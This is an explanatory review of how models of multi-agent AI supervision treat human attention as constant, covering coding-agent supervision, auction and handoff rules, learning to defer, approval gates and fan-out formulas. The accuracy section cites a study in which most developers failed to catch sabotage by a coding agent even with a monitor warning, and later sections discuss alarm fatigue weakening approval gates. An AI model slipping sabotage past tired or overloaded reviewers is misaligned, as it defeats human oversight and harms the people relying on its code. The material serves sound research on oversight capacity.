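# Modelling finite and fluctuating human attention in the supervision of multi-agent AI systems

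## One supervisor and several agents

One person, the *supervisor*, can oversee several robots or AI programs, called *agents*, at once because each agent works alone most of the time. Engineers studied this arrangement as supervisory control long before language models could write software, and it has since moved into ordinary office work. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes how the human's role shifts from issuing commands to a program to monitoring agents that are already running, intervening where necessary, and dividing limited attention among them. Close supervision may be feasible with one agent, but it is not with hundreds.

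Mathematical models of this arrangement are used to decide which agent takes which task and when to call the supervisor in. Most of them treat the supervisor as equally available, fast and accurate regardless of the time of day or how much work is waiting. This *constant-attention assumption* keeps the mathematics simple, but no real person works this way. The difficulty is finding a more realistic assumption that is still simple enough to compute with.

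### A developer with several coding agents

Software development is the clearest current case. A coding agent is an AI program that takes a written instruction, writes the code, runs the tests and tries to fix what fails. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "parallel AI coding" for running several independent coding-agent sessions at once. In its example, a developer opens three sessions: one to build a user interface feature, one to fix a server-side bug, and one to write tests. The bug session pauses for clarification while the other two continue. After the developer replies, the interface session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme as well.

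People run several agents at once because agents take time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, that an agent may need minutes or hours for a long task, so its user can start a second task instead of watching the first, and step in only for clarification, review or correction. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom had two to four sessions open at once. These developers also said they used parallel sessions to fill idle time. But with five or six agents running, one of them was nearly always answering a question or redirecting an agent, and compared the work to coding full time again.

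The agents make different kinds of requests. *The Flow Is Gone*, Danjou's account of working as a developer with seven terminals open, describes one agent that needs a decision about error handling, another that has finished a feature and needs a review, a third that has stopped for a permission and a fourth that has no brief for its next task. Some of these requests take seconds and others need real thought, and it is hard to tell which from the alert. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer's complaint that agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same level of concern, as if one wanted its juice box opened and another had cut a finger and was bleeding.

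Long and colleagues divide the developer's work into coordination and monitoring. Coordination means splitting up the work, putting it in order and keeping two agents from editing the same file. Monitoring means noticing that an agent has finished, stalled, failed or asked for something. The interviewees found monitoring hard, and the events they missed most often were questions and errors, which needed an immediate response. A developer would return to a window and find that the agent had been stuck for some time.

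Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the workforce of the AI developer Anthropic, an unusual company where by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. They call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. According to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, a news report on the study (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for human input. This does not by itself show that supervisors are overloaded, because an agent waits even when its supervisor is in a meeting or at lunch. Hochstein also points out that the study does not establish whether keeping agents busy matters much to the business.

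### Who does the task, and when to call the human

A model of task assignment has to represent dependencies between tasks and differences in skill and cost between agents, as well as which agents are free. Long and colleagues describe a case in which two changes to a support portal, a repair and a new feature, touch the same file. Their planning tool recommends making the changes in sequence, and the developer gives both to one agent while other agents work on unrelated tasks. In some models, the supervisor can also be assigned tasks.

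Calling the human is a separate decision. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, picture two coding agents that work for the same person. One is writing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines the day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can search the project's tests and past discussions for the answer, which takes time and may turn up nothing, or it can ask at once and work on other parts of the task while it waits. But every question takes up attention that another agent may need more. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always find the best order in which to answer, because adding a task can reverse the best order of two others.

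The two decisions affect each other. An agent given a task beyond its ability will ask questions more often, so a careless assignment can later leave the supervisor with a queue of questions.

An *auction* is one way of making such decisions. Agents submit bids and the best bid wins. Foster gives the Contract Net Protocol as the classical precedent. In it, the nodes of a network announce tasks, bid for them and award contracts. Suppose a warehouse has an item to fetch. A program announces the job, each robot calculates how much time or battery charge the trip would take, and the robot with the lowest figure gets the job. No money need change hands, since the bids are only numbers for comparison. Each robot needs information only about its own situation, and no participant needs information about the whole system. The same procedure can allocate the supervisor's help. Agents with questions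 bid according to how much they stand to gain from an answer, and the highest bidder gets the supervisor's next free slot. These bids depend on the supervisor, because an agent cannot calculate the value of help without estimating how soon it will come and how good it will be.

A *handoff* is the transfer of a decision or of control between an agent and the supervisor, in either direction. An *escalation* is a handoff in which the agent sends an action or a question to the supervisor for a decision. It has several stages: the agent detects that it needs help and sends a request, and the supervisor notices the request, recalls or reconstructs what the agent was doing, decides, and gives the work back. Time can be lost at any stage. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues had concentrated on one window for a while and, on returning to another, could neither remember nor find the instructions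 given there. An escalation rule determines which cases go to the supervisor. Foster describes the trade-off: an interruption delays the work and takes up attention, while an agent that proceeds alone may make an irreversible error. The rule can change during the day. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short.

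### Availability, speed and accuracy

"Attention" in these models refers to at least three quantities, and a model can represent one carefully while keeping the others fixed.

*Availability* is whether the supervisor can take up a request when it arrives. In the model of Wang and colleagues, time is divided into periods. The human is available in each period with a fixed probability and, when available, answers at most one question per period. If the probability is one in four, a lone question takes four periods on average to be answered. A developer who is at the desk but misses one agent's alert because they are absorbed in another agent's session is unavailable to the first agent.

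*Speed* is how long the supervisor takes to handle a request after starting on it. This includes reading what the agent has done and recovering the context, which can easily take longer than making the decision. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer takes one period, whatever the question. That simplification is reasonable for choosing a time zone but poor for reviewing a large change.

*Accuracy* is whether the decision is right. Danjou recounts how a coding agent built a feature on the hidden assumption that a different part of the product would always be switched on. Danjou and the rest of the team reviewed the code, but everyone missed the assumption until users ran into the bug. A model that counts only waiting times would treat those reviews as successes. A study of more than 100 developers, cited by Long and colleagues, suggests that this was not an isolated case. In the study,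 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning. Wang and colleagues say they assume that every answer is correct in order to separate timing and capacity from reliability.

The components also trade off against one another. A supervisor who skims clears the queue faster but catches fewer errors, so a measured gain in speed may come with an unmeasured loss of accuracy.

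### Three ways attention departs from a constant

Attention is finite even when it does not fluctuate. Hochstein reports an estimate from the Anthropic study of how long people would need just to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. By this estimate, people in engineering and research could not read everything even if they never got tired or distracted. A model can include this kind of limit and still hold attention constant otherwise, with a supervisor who takes one request at a time, always needs the same few minutes for it and never gets worse.

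Attention also varies with time and circumstances unrelated to the agents' requests. People sleep, go to meetings, and know some parts of a project better than others. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the human is available with the same probability in every period, regardless of whether they were available in the one before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real people tend to check in for a session and answer several questions in a row. This matters because a system that can anticipate a session can have its questions ready when the session starts.

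The system itself causes the most awkward departure from steady attention. A supervisor's *load* is the work that he or she has recently done or has waiting, and attention may fall as load rises. One of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said that running concurrent sessions on different features leaves the brain "fried quickly". For a finite but steady supervisor, a busy hour lengthens the queue but not the time each answer takes. When attention depends on load, the answers also become slower or worse, so agents wait longer and the backlog grows further. Sending one more request therefore changes the value of all the others. Interviews with 14 people from one research organisation make this effect plausible, but do not establish its size or the point at which it begins.

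Tiredness can belong to either of the last two cases. A supervisor may be tired at four in the morning because of the hour or because sixty reviews have come in since midnight. If requests pile up late in the shift, a log of response times will look much the same in both cases. Changing the roster helps if the hour is the cause, but only fewer or easier requests will help if the supervisor is tired from the reviews.

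### A running example

Suppose a developer supervises several identical coding agents. Each agent works alone for 12 minutes on average, then stops with a request that takes the supervisor 3 minutes to answer. The supervisor handles one request at a time, and a stopped agent stays idle until it gets its answer. It then goes back to work, and the cycle repeats. These numbers are not measurements; they were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

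Because 12 minutes is only an average, some requests will overlap. If one agent stops at minute 12 and another at minute 13, the supervisor is busy with the first until minute 15. The second agent waits two minutes for its turn and gets its answer at minute 18, so it is idle for five minutes although its request takes only three to handle.

In this basic model, the supervisor's attention is finite but constant. A half-hour meeting would make the developer unavailable, and several agents would probably have questions by the time it ended. Load could also reduce speed, with the 3 minutes becoming 4 or 5 after a run of requests. A lapse in accuracy could send an agent off on 12 minutes of useless work and bring it back with a new request, so errors add to load too. The number of agents the developer can supervise effectively, called *fan-out*, depends on which of these changes the model includes.

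To replace a constant that represents the supervisor's attention in an existing model, the modeller first has to find it. It may be part of a response time, the value an agent puts on help when it bids, or an error rate set to zero, and it often has no name. The modeller then estimates how many agents a supervisor with steady attention could handle, as a baseline, and chooses a function to describe how availability, speed or accuracy changes with the hour, the circumstances or the load. It makes sense to change the allocation rule only after this function is in place, whether the rule orders a queue, runs an auction, triggers a handoff or sets the rate of escalation. The last step is to test the model with people, because a simulated supervisor tires only in the way the modeller specified.

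## Where auction and handoff models hold attention constant

To find the constant-attention assumption in a model, a modeller can look at each point where the human does something, such as approving a plan or answering a question, and check which variables determine how soon the human responds, how long the work takes and how likely the result is to be right. A chance of success written q(x) depends only on the task x, while q(x, t, L) also depends on the time t and the load L.

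A model assumes constant attention if it gives a request exactly the same values whether the request arrives at ten in the morning as the day's first or at four in the morning after sixty others. Often a model has no term for the time a human takes or for human mistakes, which is equivalent to setting that time or the error rate to zero.

### Announcement, bid, award and execution

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes an auction for a network of computers that divide a problem among themselves. Its example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. A node with a task to give out is the task's manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor.

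The manager broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, defines which nodes are eligible, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. In the traffic example, the manager wants nodes with sensors in its own area, and each bidder supplies its position and sensor types. While working, nodes rank the announcements they receive, but they normally bid only once they are idle. The manager ranks the bids and can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. The contractor executes the task and reports back, while the manager monitors the work and processes the results.

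The protocol accounts for contractors' load. An eligible node can reply that it is busy. When most nodes are busy, the procedure can run in reverse, so that a node announces when it becomes idle and a manager with a waiting task sends it a contract directly. The protocol does not account for managers' load in this way. Smith assumes that the parts of a node that handle messages, negotiate contracts and carry out tasks all run at the same time, so reading bids and reports takes nothing away from the node's other work. The protocol also sets no cap on the number of contracts one manager may monitor.

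These assumptions are reasonable for computers, but a human manager reads one report at a time and has other work to do. An engineer who uses the protocol with a human manager implicitly assumes that the person has unlimited attention.

Auctions for teams of robots keep the same steps but often change how the robots compute and compare bids. The widely used Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA) has no central auctioneer. Each robot builds a list of tasks by repeatedly adding the one that most improves its own plan, then exchanges bids with its neighbours and gives up any task for which another robot has bid higher. *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed bidding formula with a neural network that uses features such as a task's distance from the robot and from its planned route. The problem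 it addresses involves no human, so the bids need no term for one. But if the robots had to stop for help during a task, the nearest robot could be the wrong winner, because its bid would leave out the time spent waiting for an answer.

Wicke and Luke (2017), in *Bounty Hunting and Human-Agent Group Task Allocation*, note that little research covers task allocation in mixed groups of humans and agents. They draw on earlier simulations in which four robots fetch balls from a small soccer field. One version added two collaborators that bid heavily for tasks at random and moved ten times more slowly than the robots. Wicke and Luke treat them as stand-ins for unreliable people. The auction's performance fell considerably, because each task belongs exclusively to its winner and a slow winner delays it. Under a rival method, bounty hunting, several agents may pursue the same task for a rising reward,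 and its best variant performed about as well with the slow collaborators as without them. The experiment shows how much bids based on wrong estimates can harm an auction. It is weaker evidence about tiredness, since the collaborators' speed did not change over time.

### A supervisor above the auction

Galati, Primatesta and Rizzo (2023), in *Auction-Based Task Allocation and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems with Human Supervision*, give a human authority over the auction. In their simulated rescue, three robots clear blocked areas, put out fires and reach two people. The program assigns tasks in order of priority, giving each to the capable robot with the shortest path to it and considering busy robots only if none is free. The supervisor can reject the finished plan, force a robot to do a task by a set time, or change the capability that a task requires.

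The algorithm takes the supervisor's input from two tables. TCᴴ lists the capabilities that the supervisor demands for each task, and Cp lists forced assignments and their completion times. The algorithm copies these entries into its own tables and auctions the remaining tasks around them. Another table, RC(t), describes the robots' capabilities as a function of time, because a robot can lose a sensor in the middle of an operation, but no table describes the supervisor's capabilities.

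Approval takes no time in this model, which calculates a task's completion time as its start time plus the robot's travel time. Galati and colleagues report that the program computes the initial rescue plan in 2.27 seconds on a laptop, compared with 5.32 seconds with a standard path planner. A supervisor who then spent three minutes reading the plan would take about 80 times as long as the program took to compute it, but the model would show no delay.

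The model also omits the effort of approving plans. The auction minimises path length, so reviewing ten plans counts the same as reviewing one. Nor does the model include any probability that the supervisor approves a bad plan or forces a bad assignment. Galati and colleagues also assume that every robot completes its scheduled tasks successfully, so a mistaken approval could never show up in the simulation.

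They recognise that supervisors have limits. They criticise an earlier system for making the human evaluate candidate plans continuously, which adds stress and takes attention away from other work, and their own design demands less. But their equations do not account for these limits. Their list of limitations includes uncertain task durations, missing deadlines and the lack of a low-level controller, but does not mention the supervisor.

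A supervisor can also change the robots' bids. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) extends CBBA so that an operator can bid on a robot's behalf. In the paper's example, a ground robot bids 10 to deliver medical supplies and a drone bids 6. The operator knows that the building is unstable and that the heavier ground robot could make it worse, so they replace the drone's bid with 11 so that it outbids the ground robot. Robots' bids have priority 0 and the operator's have priority 1, and the higher-priority bid for a given robot and task always prevails.

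Guillet and colleagues varied how often a simulated operator intervened, from never to on every task, in 880 runs with four robots and 50 tasks. The operator could foresee some of the follow-up work that a robot would find at its destination. Intervention cut delays to this work by at least two thirds in every scenario, and the share of robots matched to the right follow-up work rose roughly linearly with the intervention rate. But the simulated operator answers instantly and is as accurate on the fiftieth task as on the first. With a person who slowed down or made more mistakes, that share could level off or fall at high intervention rates, and the experiment cannot show where. The operator's fixed priority is also a risk if the robots lose contact with the operator, because the last bid stays in force and no robot has the authority to replace it.

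### The value of calling the human

In handoff models, the choice is between the agent's decision and the human's. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, credit a basic rule to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999): transfer the decision if the expected utility of doing so is higher than that of deciding alone. Expected utility is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a task is worth V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Let h be the human's chance of success, a the agent's, and k the cost of interrupting the human. The agent should call the human when

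V × (h − a) > k.

Horvitz and colleagues, who studied alerts to computer users, partly depart from the constant-attention assumption. They let the cost of an interruption (k in this notation) vary with what the user was attending to. The chance of success, h, stays constant unless the modeller specifies variables for it to depend on.

The left-hand side of the rule can also serve as an agent's bid for the supervisor's next free slot:

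bid = value × (human success − agent success).

This simple version is enough to show the constant's effect, though Dahiya and colleagues' index rule and Costen and colleagues' bidding scheme allocate human help in more elaborate ways.

Suppose the supervisor succeeds 90% of the time. One agent is fixing a bug, a task worth 10, and would succeed 60% of the time alone, so it bids 10 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 3.0. Another is writing tests, a task worth 8, and would succeed 70% of the time alone, so it bids 8 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 1.6. Both tasks would gain from help, but the supervisor takes the bug fix first because its bid is higher.

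If the supervisor is tired and succeeds only 65% of the time, the correct bids are 0.5 for the bug fix and −0.4 for the tests. If the agents keep assuming a 90% success rate, the testing agent still bids 1.6 and gets its turn, and the handoff lowers the tests' chance of success from 70% to 65%. The predicted total gain from the two handoffs is 4.6, but the real expected gain is 0.1.

Fatigue can also change the order of the bids. If the tasks also include a database migration worth 30, which the agent would get right 75% of the time, its bid is 4.5 with a fresh supervisor, and it goes first. With the tired supervisor, its correct bid is −3.0, the lowest of all. Any error in the estimate of the human's success rate is multiplied by the task's value, so an outdated estimate does the most damage on the highest-stakes tasks, where a designer is most likely to want a human decision.

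### Waiting for an answer

The basic rule also leaves out what happens when the human does not reply. Scerri and colleagues met this problem in Electric Elves, a system that ran for more than six months at a University of Southern California research institute. Each user had a software assistant, Friday, that handled tasks such as rescheduling meetings. An early version sometimes passed a decision to its user and waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. Performance improved, but Friday once wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because a user did not reply in time.

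Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handoff with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A step marked D buys time, for instance by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. To compare strategies, the agent needs the quality of each party's decision, the probability of a reply at each moment, the cost of keeping the team waiting, and the cost and benefit of any postponement. If the human has until time T and the agent then takes over, the expected utility is

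∫₀ᵀ p(t) [h(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [a(T) − W(T)].

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T. The functions h(t) and a(t) now stand for the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. The integral covers cases where the human replies in time, and the last term covers those where the agent takes over.

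Availability varies in this model. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation, an hour for a user with a handheld computer, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. If the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same throughout the wait, as they assumed, H(5)A obtains the human's decision in 63% of cases at the workstation but only 8% on the handheld. A strategy that works in the office can therefore fail when the user leaves, so Friday had to change strategy with the user's location.

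The variable t runs from the start of one decision to its deadline, and no variable counts the other requests the user has received, so the modelled user answers the twentieth question of an afternoon as quickly and as well as the first. The general model allows decision quality to change with time, because a person may learn more or think for longer. For the meetings application, Scerri and colleagues held quality constant within each decision.

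Holding attention constant affects which strategy comes out best. Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that has handed over a decision should wait indefinitely if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate. But a supervisor with a growing backlog becomes less likely to reply in the next minute, so the argument for waiting no longer holds and the agent may do better to take the decision back.

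### Learning to defer

Scerri and colleagues estimated the quality of decisions by hand. *Learning to defer* uses data instead, training a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human expert's. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad each outcome is. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the standard version. For a case x with correct answer y, the loss is

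- 0 if the system answers correctly,
- 1 if the system answers wrongly,
- c(x, y) if the system defers to the expert.

In the simplest form, c(x, y) is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 when right. A more general form multiplies the expert's error by a weight and adds a constant penalty β for each consultation. With a weight of 1, the average loss from deferring is the expert's chance of error plus β, so the best policy is to defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than β. This is the expected-value rule again, with β as the penalty for interruption.

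The paper defines an expert as "a fixed predictor", and neither c nor β takes time or load as an input. The expected loss is an average over separate cases, so deferring one case doesn't affect how well the expert handles the next, whether the system defers 5% of its cases or 95%.

Much of the theory addresses a different problem, which is that the loss jumps between values and is hard to minimise directly. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced one for problems with more than two possible answers and proved that it is consistent, meaning that its minimiser makes the best possible deferral decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) studies such guarantees for several experts, each with a separate cost function. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*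 (2026) still assumes fixed experts, each with a known fee. The guarantees apply only to the loss as written, so if an expert's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.65 after training, a consistent method still gives the policy that was best for the expert in the training data.

A modeller can capture some variation in attention by adding the hour of the day to the description x of each case, so that the expert's errors can depend on the hour. The expert's workload is harder to add because the system's own deferrals create it. Each deferral changes the conditions for later ones, so the cases are no longer independent.

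*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that accounts for each expert's limited capacity but not for the effect of workload on accuracy. It trains a model to predict each expert's probability of deciding a given case correctly. It then uses constraint programming, a search for the best assignment within a set of limits, to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's capacity. An analyst with room for 50 cases gets at most 50, but the analyst's predicted accuracy does not depend on how many of them are already done. A person's accuracy more plausibly declines before the limit, and FALCON, a deferral method for experts who tire, models such a decline.

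### Approval gates for AI agents

Many current AI agents use a simpler handoff called an *approval gate*, in which the agent stops before certain actions and waits for a person to approve them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends mandatory human approval, where appropriate, in high-stakes areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, and explicit confirmation before an agent does anything irreversible. It allows routine, reversible actions to go ahead on standing permissions.

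A gate of this kind depends on the risk of the action but not on the approver's chance of being right, so the same rule applies to someone who reads every line and someone who approves everything. If one action in 100 is harmful, an approver who catches 90% of harmful actions lets through one harmful action in every 1,000 requests. At the 56% acceptance rate from the sabotage study that Long and colleagues cite, between five and six get through.

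Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of *span of control* from management research, where it refers to how many workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They describe human review as a potential bottleneck, since checking long chains of reasoning and switching between contexts make errors harder to detect. They also warn that people who receive too many verification requests may develop alarm fatigue and start approving them without proper checks. Too little work can also be a problem, because people who rarely do a task may lose the skill to judge it.

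As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose making some approvals deliberately harder. Low-risk steps should pass without interruption, while uncertain or unanticipated ones should require a justification or manual intervention. This should reduce the number of requests, but the extra effort depends on the state of the task, not on the supervisor's current load. If a shared database fails and ten agents hit the unexpected error at once, all ten requests become more demanding just when the queue is longest. Elsewhere in the framework, they say that whoever delegates a task should know the current load of whoever receives it, human or AI. Applying this requirement to the supervisor would make the approval rule account for load, but it would still require an equation relating load to errors, which the framework does not supply.

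### Why modellers keep the constant

A model that holds human attention constant can treat requests as independent, so each agent can calculate its bid alone and a deferral system can judge each case individually. This doesn't work if attention depends on load, because each request then affects the others.

CBBA's guarantee that the robots will agree on an allocation holds only if the value a task adds does not increase as a robot's task list grows. Rodriguez and colleagues dropped this condition for their learned bids. One of their networks produced better allocations than the standard formula, with a median of about 90% of the optimum for teams of five. But in 95 of 1,000 test cases, the robots failed to agree within the permitted number of rounds. A bid that included the supervisor's load could cause similar failures, because each award would change the other agents' bids.

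Another obstacle is that few projects have the data to estimate how accuracy changes with load. This requires decisions by the same person at different loads, along with the correct answers. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 140 checked decisions. With four levels of load and three kinds of task, that becomes roughly 1,700 decisions for each supervisor. DeCCaF was designed for training data with only one expert's decision per case, and Galati and colleagues used no real data.

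Treating attention as constant does no harm in some settings. If one agent needs the supervisor for three minutes every hour, the supervisor is busy 5% of the time and has most of an hour to recover between requests. Load stays close to zero and barely affects speed or accuracy. Attention still varies with the time of day, even when requests are rare, and the supervisor may be asleep when an alert arrives at four in the morning.

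Holding attention constant is also harmless if the decision would be the same at any plausible level of attention. A modeller can check this by calculating each bid at the highest and lowest success rates the supervisor is likely to have. With no penalty for interruptions, the bug fix passes because its bid is positive at both 0.9 and 0.65, while the tests and the migration fail because their bids change sign. Where agents compete for one slot, the order of the bids must also stay the same. For a simple decision about whether to hand over, the modeller may only need to know whether the supervisor's success rate is above 0.7 for the tests and above 0.75 for the migration, rather than the full curve of accuracy against load.

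## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

A modeller can begin by assuming that the supervisor's attention is finite but steady. The number of agents the supervisor can handle then depends on two durations. *Neglect time* is how long an agent can work acceptably without the supervisor. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor needs to bring the agent back to acceptable work. In the running example, the neglect time is 12 minutes and the interaction time is 3 minutes.

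### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of the supervisor's time that one agent takes up. Each agent alternates between neglect and interaction, so its share is

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time).

In the example this is 3/15, or 20%. If each agent takes a fifth of the developer's time, five agents take all of it. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, is therefore the inverse of the share:

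fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same formula by counting the agents a supervisor can deal with while one works alone. If that agent works alone for 12 minutes, the supervisor can deal with four others for 3 minutes each. The "plus one" in the formula is the agent working alone.

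Five agents is an upper limit, which the developer can reach only if the agents stop in turn, exactly one every three minutes, and the developer never pauses, switches between agents instantly and always knows which one needs help. The formula also assumes that the agents are identical and that none depends on another.

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable work. In Olsen and Goodrich's model, a robot becomes less effective the longer the user ignores it, and neglect time ends when its effectiveness drops below a chosen minimum. A higher minimum therefore means a shorter neglect time and a lower fan-out. They warn against maximising neglect time for its own sake. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the user can neglect it for longer and supervise more robots, but each robot gets less done.

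### Measuring the two times

Interaction time is hard to measure because supervisors spend most of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divide it into four activities: checking all the robots and choosing one, recovering the context, solving the problem, and giving the command. A record of clicks and keystrokes captures only the last activity, which they consider a minor part of interaction time when there are several robots.

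Olsen and Wood's participants directed simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a user, by placing a robot at a random location, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high. Real users noticed dead ends ahead and redirected the robot early, and they often set short, easy goals because they did not trust it with harder ones.

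Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. To measure fan-out, they gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. They then divided activity time by fan-out to estimate interaction time.

Their version of the formula divides activity time by interaction time and has no "plus one", because activity time includes the interaction if the agent stays active during it. A robot that keeps moving while it receives instructions would have an activity time of 12 + 3 = 15 minutes and a fan-out of 5. A coding agent that sits idle until it gets an answer has an activity time of 12 minutes and a fan-out of 4. Both figures describe the same team of five, because if the agents stop exactly in turn, four are working at any moment while the fifth gets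 its answer.

In the main test, eight people ran eight races each for cash prizes, using three types of robot with identical controls. If the formula is right, the estimated interaction time should be the same for all three types. Robots that stopped at obstacles had a fan-out of 1.46, robots that bounced off them 2.94, and robots that planned a route around them 5.11. The estimated interaction time stayed between 2.77 and 3.06, and the differences were not statistically significant. When a smaller display forced users to scroll, the estimate rose by 25% to 46%. The formula therefore seems useful for comparing interfaces, but these results test only its consistency, because Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time from the formula rather than observing it directly.

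Another of their tests suggests that interaction time varies even for the same robot and controls. When they slowed the bouncing robots down so that people could keep more of them going, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, and the estimated interaction time rose by 39%. Olsen and Wood attribute the longer interaction time to monitoring and switching between more robots. If the 3 minutes in the running example came from watching a developer with one or two agents, a similar rise would increase the interaction time to about 4.2 minutes and cut the fan-out from 5 to just under 4.

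Crandall and colleagues measured both times with one robot and a distracting second task. In their main study, 40 students guided a simulated robot through mazes. Whenever a student finished with the robot, the program kept them away from it for a random period of up to a minute and gave them arithmetic problems or another robot to guide. From the results, Crandall and colleagues drew one curve showing how performance falls during neglect and another showing how it recovers when the person returns. The recovery curve includes the seconds the person spends working out what the robot is doing, so it captures part of the time lost in switching.

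The curves differed greatly between control methods. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40% of its capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction were at or near zero. Crandall and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot in a condemned building, with eight users who played Tetris as the second task. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but errors in estimating its position lowered its peak performance.

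### Adding the time agents wait

A stopped agent may wait before the supervisor begins to help it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this *wait time* to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

Cummings and Mitchell describe three sources of waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It also waits during the interaction, while the operator works out the problem and chooses a solution. And it waits if the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They call this a loss of *situation awareness*, which is an understanding of what is happening and what is about to happen. In the formula, interaction time already includes waiting during the interaction, so the added term covers only queues and failures to notice.

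Cummings and Mitchell estimated these waits in a simulated mission in which each participant supervised four unmanned aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The 12 participants, mostly military officers or trainees, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

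Three participants used each of four levels of software support. The lowest level presented the schedule as a table and the next as a timeline. The third level also predicted busy periods and recommended changes. At the highest level, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Failures to notice caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop was for the most automated level, which was meant to remove most of the queues and interactions. Automation can answer some requests, but the operator still has to notice the ones it cannot handle.

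More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller report on the experiment, found the worst performance at the automation level that predicted busy periods. Users at that level kept trying to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed. The most automated level scored best on several measures, but its users allowed more mistaken strikes on friendly targets.

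The percentages are rough. Each level had only three participants, so one unusually slow person could change a result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising. They counted an operator as failing to notice a problem when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so someone who was thinking without touching the controls may have counted as unaware. Participants always supervised four aircraft, so the 67% is a fall in a calculated limit. The experiment did not test whether people would fail with five aircraft and succeed with two.

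If each coding agent in the running example waits 3 minutes per cycle before the developer turns to it, the corrected formula gives 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents instead of 5. This estimate is conservative because the formula counts the agent's wait as the supervisor's work. With three agents, the developer would be busy for only 9 minutes of each 18-minute cycle.

Wait time also depends on the number of agents, so a wait measured with one team size does not apply to another. A standard queueing model can estimate it. Suppose the working and answering times vary randomly around their averages of 12 and 3 minutes, following exponential distributions, and the developer notices every request at once and answers in order of arrival. The model then gives these values:

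| Agents | Average wait (minutes) | Developer busy | Agents working on average | Fan-out with this wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 55% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 69% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
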